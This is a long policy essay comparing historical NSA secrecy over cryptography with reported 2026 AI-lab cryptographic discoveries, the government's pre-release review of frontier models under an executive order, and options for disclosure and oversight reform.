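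The NSA's influence on DES also did harm. A Senate committee reported in 1978 that the agency had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours by trying possible keys. Outsiders also suspected a back door for years because the changes to the cipher's tables were unexplained, although those changes had made it stronger.

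IBM could protect DES quietly because nobody was using it yet. For a cryptographic method already in use, the nearest equivalent would be to urge everyone to replace it, citing only the threat from quantum computers. That would hide the discovery, but users who thought they had ten years to do so would have little reason to hurry.

### Pressure on academics and inventors, 1977–78

In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warning that its members might break arms-export rules by publishing or presenting work on cryptography. He did not mention his employer. The agency said he had acted on his own, and a Senate committee accepted this.

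The letter still had an effect. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology delayed mailing copies of a paper on RSA, a new encryption method, to thousands of people who had requested it. At a conference that October, Martin Hellman of Stanford presented papers for two of his students because a university lawyer thought the students would be harder to defend than a professor. The RSA paper appeared in a journal in February 1978. In May the Justice Department advised the White House that using the export rules to stop private researchers from publishing cryptographic ideas was unconstitutional.

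Secrecy would have protected the NSA's ability to read foreign messages, but it would have denied businesses and individuals the better encryption they needed. Secrecy could not have lasted long anyway. Mathematicians at GCHQ had secretly invented both RSA and Hellman's own method by 1974, and academics rediscovered them within about four years. GCHQ acknowledged its earlier work only in 1997.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the Patent Office order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defence agency says that publishing the patent application would harm national security. An inventor who breaks the order can be imprisoned for up to two years.

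In April 1978 the NSA obtained secrecy orders on two patent applications. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had applied to patent an encryption device, and Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle had applied to patent an inexpensive voice scrambler. The orders barred the inventors from discussing their devices, and potential customers had to go without them. Both orders ended after the inventors publicly protested, Davida's in June and Nicolai's in October. A House committee examined the cases in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

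The act would be a poor fit for an AI company's discovery because it applies to patent applications, and a company that finds a mathematical weakness has no need to file one.

### Voluntary review after 1981

Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then tried persuasion. The American Council on Education formed a study group that included Davida, Hellman and the NSA's general counsel. In February 1981 the group proposed that authors voluntarily send cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. The agency would explain any requested cuts as far as secrecy allowed, and a five-member committee would advise on disputes. Authors could still publish whatever they liked. Davida dissented, arguing that restraints on research would leave civilian systems less secure.

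The NSA would have learned of discoveries before the people who depended on the affected systems, usually by only a few weeks. The scheme did not stop public cryptography from growing, and a request for secrecy could fail even when the author's employer agreed. In 1989 Xerox agreed to an NSA request not to publish a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of the students whose work Hellman had presented in 1977, but a reviewer gave a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

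These cases mostly concerned ways to protect information, which the NSA feared foreigners would use. DES is the closest precedent for keeping a method of attack secret. It suggests that such a secret can last for many years, but only a few organisations could have found the method in 1974. In 2026, at least two American companies separately found weaknesses within months.

### Anthropic's lattice results

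On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results from an unreleased Claude model, which had found a new quantum attack on the mathematics underlying ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the main post-quantum standards. Both standards depend on certain lattice problems being hard even for a quantum computer. A lattice is a regular grid of points, in this case in hundreds of dimensions.

The computation required for the attack grows more slowly with key length than it does for older attacks. TechSpot's *Tech giants and NSA urge encryption overhaul following undisclosed AI discoveries* reports that the attack is considerably slower than older ones at the key sizes now in use and is faster only at far larger sizes. Anthropic still recommended both standards, although it said the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices".

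Before publishing, Anthropic showed the work to the US government and to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of outside cryptographers. Sabin (2026) reports in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the panel found the attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks that are already impractical. Other specialists could then check the published work. Full publication was fairly easy to justify here because nobody could use the method against a real system.

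### The warning of 2 December

Two days later, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a joint statement on a different subject, cryptography. In the text published by the NSA, the agencies said that American AI companies had "disclosed discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". They added that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". Read literally, this does not rule out a threat that comes later or affects only a few targets.

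The agencies did not name the companies or the affected methods. They did not explain how an attack would work, what it would cost or whether it needed a quantum computer. They also did not say when the companies had told them or when the public would learn more.

In a separate release, the NSA urged operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It told them to find and remove several encryption methods that the government does not approve for those networks. Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA did not describe these methods as broken, so the list is weak evidence about what the companies found. The NSA left the lattice standards unchanged in its guidance and suggested longer keys for some older methods as a stopgap.

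Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle endorsed the advice the same day. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that his company had been "briefed on something" and that it was "a big deal". Cloudflare carries a large share of the world's web traffic, so warning it early could protect many people at once. Early warning also allowed a few firms to plan using information their customers did not have.

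On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It also promised a faster timetable for retiring older methods. Soghoian (2026) objected in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the assessment seemed to cover only the published lattice work.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses were in the mathematics, had "always existed", did not affect the post-quantum standards and were unconnected to the lattice papers. Both companies said they would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, critical systems first, in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

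They also said they had told the government "promptly", but they withheld both the dates and the methods, so outsiders cannot check the claim. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that private talks had been going on since the summer. His unnamed sources said the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told the Financial Times that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). He agreed that there was no immediate threat. The centre also said that the discovery concerned methods already in use, separate from the lattice work. This is useful confirmation from a second government, although the centre was relying on a briefing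 from the NSA, with which Britain works closely.

### An agency that breaks codes hears first

The NSA defends American military networks, but it is also the government's main codebreaking agency. It warned on 2 December that adversaries were "already collecting encrypted information to decrypt once the capabilities become available". The NSA can do the same. Surveillance rules that The Guardian published in 2013 allowed it to keep encrypted messages for as long as it might need to break them.

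An early report of a cryptographic weakness is therefore worth more to the NSA than an early report of a Chrome flaw. Patching Chrome stops further break-ins on updated machines, but changing an encryption method protects only future messages, not those an agency has already recorded. If the NSA learned of the weaknesses in the summer, it had several months to study them and keep collecting traffic from people who had no reason to change their encryption.

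No public evidence shows that the agency used the discoveries this way. The December warning counts against the idea that it simply wanted to exploit them, because foreign governments could read the warning too, and those that upgrade their systems will be harder to spy on. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Paoletto quotes the mathematician Edoardo Persichetti, who called such a warning from the agency "quite rare".

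Soghoian asks whether the NSA had found the weaknesses before the companies did. The agency employs many mathematicians and has kept such knowledge secret before, as with differential cryptanalysis. If it already knew, the companies' reports would have shown that others could now find the same weaknesses, which would be a good reason to warn the public. But the warning is equally consistent with the agency first learning of them in 2026.

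The government's equities review offers little reassurance. Under its charter, the NSA receives reports of flaws in cryptographic functions it has certified or approved, and must then submit them to the other agencies. The public does not know whether that clause applies here, or whether the board considered the discoveries at all. The review of an ordinary flaw can at least end with a report to the product's maker, but the closest equivalent for a method that everyone uses is a standards body such as NIST.

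The agency may soon hear of such discoveries even earlier. On 6 December, Reuters reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered research on cryptography at the NSA's request (*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, Geo News, 2026). Anthropic had stopped in October and Google in November. Reuters' two unnamed sources said the agency was considering security clearances for people who do such sensitive work, and a "first look" at any significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them.

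OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. There is a reasonable case for this, because a leaked method could expose banks, hospitals and military networks for years. VandeHei also reports that intelligence officials feared China would steal the companies' research.

But stopping the research also stops companies from testing the methods that everyone is supposed to adopt next. Anthropic's lattice paper is an example of what such testing can find. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months and mentioned estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind. On those figures, the pause used up almost two thirds of the lead. Foreign researchers at American companies might also lose access to their own results. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would carry on, because "there is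 no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

According to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), the NSA replied on 8 December that it was protecting AI companies from foreign spies and "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". This denial is so general that it does not rule out a pause in one field.

The reported proposals would give the NSA more power than the 1981 scheme did. Under that scheme, authors could ignore the agency, and the study group wanted a committee to hear disputes. Reuters mentions no such committee in the new proposals. A formal ban on publishing might fail for the reasons the Justice Department gave in 1978, but a court would have nothing to rule on if a company stopped publishing voluntarily.

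### Four ways to disclose

Whoever holds a discovery like this can publish everything, warn people without giving details, prove that the discovery is real without revealing the method, or keep quiet until a fixed date.

| Option | What attackers get | What defenders get |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | The method, which they can use or improve | All the facts, and outside experts who can test the replacements |
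| Warning without details | Confirmation that a weakness exists, and perhaps clues | A reason to hurry, but little help in deciding what to replace first |
| Proof that reveals no method | Certainty that a search could succeed, and usually its target | Certainty that the danger is real, and some idea of its size |
| Delay until a set date | Nothing, unless the secret leaks or they rediscover it | A head start for those who hear privately, and nothing for anyone else until the date |

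Full publication is normal in academic cryptography, but it does not guarantee a quick repair. In 2004 Chinese researchers showed that they could produce two different files with the same MD5 hash, which made MD5 unsafe for digital signatures. Eight years later, one of Microsoft's certificate systems still used MD5, and the Flame spyware exploited this to pose as a genuine Windows update. Publication works best when an attack is far from practical, as with the lattice results, because defenders can start replacing the vulnerable method before anyone can use the attack.

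On 2 December the government chose to issue **a warning without details**. It prompted Google and Mozilla to speed up their moves to newer encryption, but it also caused a lot of confusion. Experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, while Tangermann (2026) ran the headline *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply, and Cloudflare's shares rose by more than 10%. Soghoian worries that frightened organisations will rush their upgrades and cause outages.

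Even a vague warning can reveal too much. In 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the system that translates web addresses into the numeric addresses computers use. Many vendors secretly prepared patches and released them together on 8 July. Kaminsky planned to keep the details private for about a month, but another researcher publicly guessed the main idea 13 days after the release. Today's AI models could help people work out a flaw from such clues much faster.

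A zero-knowledge proof could show whether a warning is real without revealing the method behind it. Shafi Goldwasser, whom Anthropic and OpenAI cite in their joint statement, helped invent these proofs in the 1980s. In a simple version, a sceptic sets random challenges, and someone who doesn't know the secret has a 50% chance of passing each one. The chance of passing 30 in a row by luck is less than one in a billion, and the answers reveal nothing about the secret except that the prover knows it.

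In March 2026, Google's quantum researchers used a zero-knowledge proof to show that they had designed a more efficient quantum attack on cryptography used by digital currencies, without publishing the design. Anyone who checks such a proof learns exactly what claim it establishes, so the discoverer usually has to name the affected cryptographic method. The proof can also be less useful than it sounds. If it showed only that an attack takes a million times fewer steps than expected, a hospital still would not know whether anyone had the resources to run it.

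A trusted panel is a simpler alternative. The Cryptography Incident Review Group could examine the undisclosed discoveries in private, as it did with the lattice results, and publish a judgement of their severity. The public would have to trust the panel, but that is easier than trusting an agency that might want to exploit the discoveries.

**A delay until a set date** gives the holder time to warn the organisations that can protect the most people, but it also does harm that can be estimated. Suppose messages must stay secret for two years, attackers will be able to break the old encryption in five years, and replacing it takes three and a half years. Messages sent with the old encryption after year three are at risk because they must still be secret in year five. If the replacement starts today, six months of messages are exposed. If secrecy delays the start by a year, that rises to 18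 months.

On balance, it is better to tell defenders early, but this does not require publishing the attack method. Most organisations only need to know which encryption to replace first and how soon. Naming the affected types of encryption would help attackers narrow their search, though a capable rival would probably examine the most widely used types anyway.

A better plan than the December warning would have NIST name the affected methods, an outside panel confirm how serious the weaknesses are, and the companies set a date for publishing the rest. NIST is not fully independent of the NSA. In 2014 it withdrew support for a random-number generator that the NSA had promoted, after leaked documents suggested the NSA had planted a back door in it. But NIST does not intercept messages, so it has less to gain from a delay than the NSA does.

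The date cannot wait for everyone to finish upgrading. If rivals are three to seven months behind, they may find the same weaknesses years before the federal deadlines of 2030 and 2031. A date in the second half of 2027 would give Anthropic and OpenAI time to complete their own upgrades and other large providers a firm deadline. Organisations still using the old encryption by then would be exposed, but they would have known for months what they had to replace.

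## An equities review for models

A model that finds a weakness is just as capable after the flaw is fixed or the cipher replaced, so someone also has to decide who may use the model. The developer has usually decided, but the White House has played a growing part since June 2026. A government could in principle weigh a model's release the way the American equities board weighs a single flaw. No government is known to do this yet, though several already test models before release.

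### What Executive Order 14409 asks of developers

The White House spent much of May deciding how strong a review it wanted. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that some officials preferred a system that let the government see new models first but not block their release. President Trump abandoned a draft order that gave the government up to 90 days with a model. The version he signed on 2 June allowed 30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

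The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out four steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop classified tests of models' hacking ability and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is building counts as covered. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others.
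3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access.

The order does not specify what happens after a bad result. It sets no standard that a model must meet, gives nobody the power to refuse a release, and rules out its use as authority for a mandatory licence. It also creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer cannot rely on it to challenge a decision.

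The order allows for conditions on how the government may use a model during the 30 days. These could permit or forbid the NSA to use a model it is reviewing to search Iranian routers for weaknesses. The order leaves the details to a framework that the White House completed in August but has not published.

Public knowledge of that framework comes from unnamed people who attended meetings on it. Axios reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. Developers have to keep detailed logs of who opens a model under review, and officials from several agencies take part. The White House asked for models as close to public release as possible. The framework leaves out open-weight models and explicitly does not restrict them after release. In September, one source described the definition of a covered model to Axios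 as "you know what I mean", and companies still did not know who in the government would review their models.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies for the document under the Freedom of Information Act (Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026)). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the national cyber director's office then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

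### How voluntary the review is

GPT-5.6 was an early test of how the government would treat a new model. OpenAI limited the launch on 26 June at the government's request. By 8 July the administration had given "the green light" for a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The wait was only 12 days, but the order had not given any official the power to withhold approval. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default".

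The Center, a liberal think tank, describes the result as licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. Two weeks before OpenAI agreed to the delay, the Commerce Department had used export controls against Anthropic's models, so any developer could see what might happen if it refused. The description seems fair for the few companies the White House deals with directly, but smaller developers appear to face no review.

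### Government testers in Washington and London

Before the order, the main American tester was CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI evaluation centre. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some on unreleased models, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. On 5 May it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers may give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

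| | Review under the June order | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers submit | Closed models near release, for up to 30 days | Models before and after release, sometimes without safeguards | Models before and after release, by agreement |
| Who tests | Officials from several agencies, using classified tests | CAISI, with an interagency group called TRAINS | The institute's own researchers |
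| What follows a bad result | Nothing stated | Nothing stated | The developer may fix the problem; the institute cannot block a release |
| Do intelligence agencies take part? | Yes, the NSA's director decides which models count as covered | Yes, the NSA joined TRAINS when it began in 2024 | British agencies got access to Mythos through the institute |

None of the three has a published rule that connects a test result to a decision. When the government acted on a reported jailbreak of Fable 5 in June, it used export-control law, which has no connection to either country's testing.

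The June order does not mention CAISI, though it lists the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, among the officials to consult. The order therefore moved the centre of American testing from a civilian office towards the NSA. CAISI also had to take down its announcement of the May agreements soon after posting it, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026).

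### Four considerations and three decisions

No government has published an assessment of a model against the equities charter's four groups of considerations. The table below is an inference from the charter's questions and the public evidence on Mythos. It assumes that the model is about four months ahead of American rivals and six months ahead of open-weight models, and that its safeguards are good but unproven.

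| Consideration | Keep it internal | Share it with vetted defenders | Release it with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence | Only the developer can look for flaws, and it has too few reviewers | Makers of major software can find and fix flaws before attackers have a similar model | Small organisations get help too, but one good jailbreak also helps attackers |
| Intelligence and operations | An agency with its own access keeps its advantage longest | Partners fix flaws that an agency might be using | Agencies lose their advantage fastest, though the developer can watch for hostile users |
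| Industry | The developer earns nothing from the model directly | Chosen companies gain an advantage over their competitors | Customers compete on similar terms |
| Other countries | Allies have to trust the developer and Washington | Allies in the programme can protect themselves, while others feel excluded | Most countries benefit, unless Washington cuts them off |

Sharing the model with vetted defenders looks best for defence at first. A six-month lead gives software makers time to find and repair many of the worst flaws. Keeping the model internal wastes that time and makes sense only if the developer cannot yet stop outsiders from stealing or misusing the model, or cannot control the model itself.

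Releasing the model with safeguards probably becomes the better choice once a rival releases a comparable one. Attackers can then use the rival's model, while a hospital or small software project outside the programme still has nothing as good. A board that followed this reasoning would first give access to vetted defenders and set a date, perhaps three months later, to consider a wider release.

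Intelligence considerations, by contrast, favor withholding the model, since an agency with its own access benefits most if nobody else gets it. The charter's questions are unweighted, so a board dominated by intelligence agencies could answer all of them honestly and still keep the model from defenders.

### Where a model differs from a flaw

A withheld model is comparable to a software flaw up to a point. Both are secrets that can serve attack or defence, and both lose value when someone else finds or builds the same thing. Trusted access to a model also resembles the charter's options between disclosure and secrecy.

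However, the charter's preference for disclosure does not justify publishing a model's weights. Disclosing a flaw can lead to a patch, but no patch can remove a model's ability to find flaws, and publishing the weights would give that ability to attackers as well as defenders. The closest equivalent to reporting a flaw is giving the model to the people who can fix software, so the preference for openness should apply to that kind of access.

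A decision about a model also affects thousands of flaws that nobody has found yet, rather than a single known flaw in one product. The board could not know in advance whether those flaws would be in Chinese routers or in software that American banks use. It would therefore have to set lasting conditions on the model's use, including rules for handling each flaw the model finds.

A president can set up the equities board by executive policy because it tells federal agencies what to do with information they already hold. A model belongs to a company, which is a legal obstacle to reviewing it the same way. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have required permission for releases unless an existing statute allowed it or Congress passed a new one. A new statute would probably also face a First Amendment challenge, though courts may be more willing to protect a company's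 algorithms and published text than a file of weights.

With a six-month lead, a decision to withhold a model could be obsolete well before the charter's annual review, so the board would have to reconsider it every two or three months. But the board could be bolder about allowing a public service than about disclosing a flaw or releasing a model's weights, because neither of those can be undone. A developer that keeps the weights can close a public service, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

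The last difference concerns the reviewers' own interests. In the equities process the NSA also has a stake in the result, but other agencies can outvote it. Under the June order the NSA's director alone makes the decision that opens the 30-day window. If the developer cooperates, the same decision can give the NSA early use of the model, and 30 days is ample time for a skilled team to build exploits with it.

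### Separating the decision from the use

One test for any reform is whether it separates the body that decides on release from the bodies that use the model. The June order formally does this by letting the developer decide when to release, but the separation fails if developers wait for the government's approval and the NSA influences that approval. Healey and Daniel's call for reform concerns which flaws the government should keep, so a review of models would need its own rules. The table below assesses five possible rules.

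| Rule | Does it separate the decision from the use? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A civilian chair | Yes, if agencies that use the model for spying or attack have no vote | The president can replace the chair |
| A fixed limit on the government's exclusive access | No, but it limits what an agency gains from delay | Officials can ask informally for more time |
| A duty to report flaws found during the review | No, but it removes much of the offensive benefit | An agency can leave findings unconfirmed |
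| Public counts | No, but they make abuse easier to notice | Numbers do not explain individual decisions |
| Allied participation | Only if allies send civilian testers | Allied spies may want the model too |

**A civilian chair** would help the most. CAISI is an obvious candidate because it has tested dozens of models and assessed Kimi K3 jointly with the British institute. The NSA could still advise CAISI and run classified tests, since nobody else knows as much about what a foreign intelligence service could do with a model. But a civilian office is not automatically independent. CAISI's previous director, Collin Burns, was reportedly pushed out after four days (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). A chair with a fixed statutory term would be harder to remove for an unwelcome decision.

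The order already sets a 30-day limit, but it does not restrict what officials can request afterwards. A better rule would give selected defenders access on the same day as the government, so that no agency had the model to itself. Officials would have to put any request to hold back a wider release in writing, and the request would lapse unless the chair renewed it.

**A duty to report** would apply to everyone who tests a model before release. If a tester confirmed a flaw in a supported product, the government would have to tell the product's maker within the charter's seven business days, without first asking whether an agency wanted to keep the flaw secret. This would prevent the safety review from becoming a source of exploits. The NSA could still search for flaws later under its own contract, where the ordinary equities process should apply.

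The government could publish information about its reviews without naming a product or revealing a test. Useful details would include how many models it reviewed, how long each review took, how often officials asked for a delay, which agencies had access and how many flaws they reported. The access logs described by Axios would provide some of these details. Developers also need to know whether the review applies to them. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes keeping the hacking tests classified while publishing a computing or capability threshold, which would make the NSA director's decisions easier to predict.

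**Allied participation** is the least settled issue. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Allies run the same software, so they have good reason to want a role. Britain's civilian testers could object if an American agency kept a model from defenders for too long. However, British spies reached Mythos through the country's testing institute, so inviting that institute could add another user to the review.

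Most existing proposals focus on checking the president instead of separating the agencies. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wants mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Tech Policy Press describes a bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would add independent audits and security testing. These would be valuable safeguards against a bad order to block a model, but if an agency quietly used a model during its review, the courts would have no order to overturn.

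### Delay, leaks and political favour

Reviews take time, and a model's lead is short. A 30-day review uses up about a sixth of a six-month lead over open-weight models and a quarter of a four-month lead over an American rival. The 90 days in the earlier draft would have used up half and three quarters of those leads. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the cut to 30 days a good change because 90 days is "more than an entire product cycle". Chinese developers have no reason to wait. A source told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" and that China "doesn't care about that".

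Much of the harm from this delay comes from the order in which people get the model. The government gets it 30 days before other trusted partners, so software makers and hospitals may have to wait along with ordinary customers. If vetted defenders got access on the first day, a month's delay to the public launch would not hold them back. Testing could also overlap with the developer's own final checks, though the White House's preference for nearly finished models leaves less room for this.

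A second worry is that reviewers will leak or lose what they receive. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that collecting sensitive details of models in federal systems could attract attackers, and the NSA and the CIA have both lost hacking tools. But testers can measure what a model can do without receiving its weights. They can send requests to a copy on the developer's computers, through accounts that the developer can close. A stolen account for a version without safeguards would still be dangerous, which is a reason to keep the number of testers small.

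Political favouritism is the hardest objection to answer. The Center for American Progress imagines a president naming one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election but not the other's. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, fears that an administration could extract concessions from companies whose revenue depends on its approval. Secrecy may also favour large companies. Data Privacy + Security Insider reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google jointly edited the draft framework. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview.

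There is no public evidence that officials have used the framework to reward or punish anyone. The fear that they might is still reasonable, since a federal judge ruled in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Published criteria, written reasons and quick access to a judge would make favouritism harder to hide, though a determined administration could still find a pretext.

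Leaving the choice entirely to developers would not remove favouritism, because they can sell early access to the customers they prefer. But each developer has less power than the White House, because a company that Anthropic turns away can apply to OpenAI, while one that the White House rejects may be unable to get a comparable model from either.
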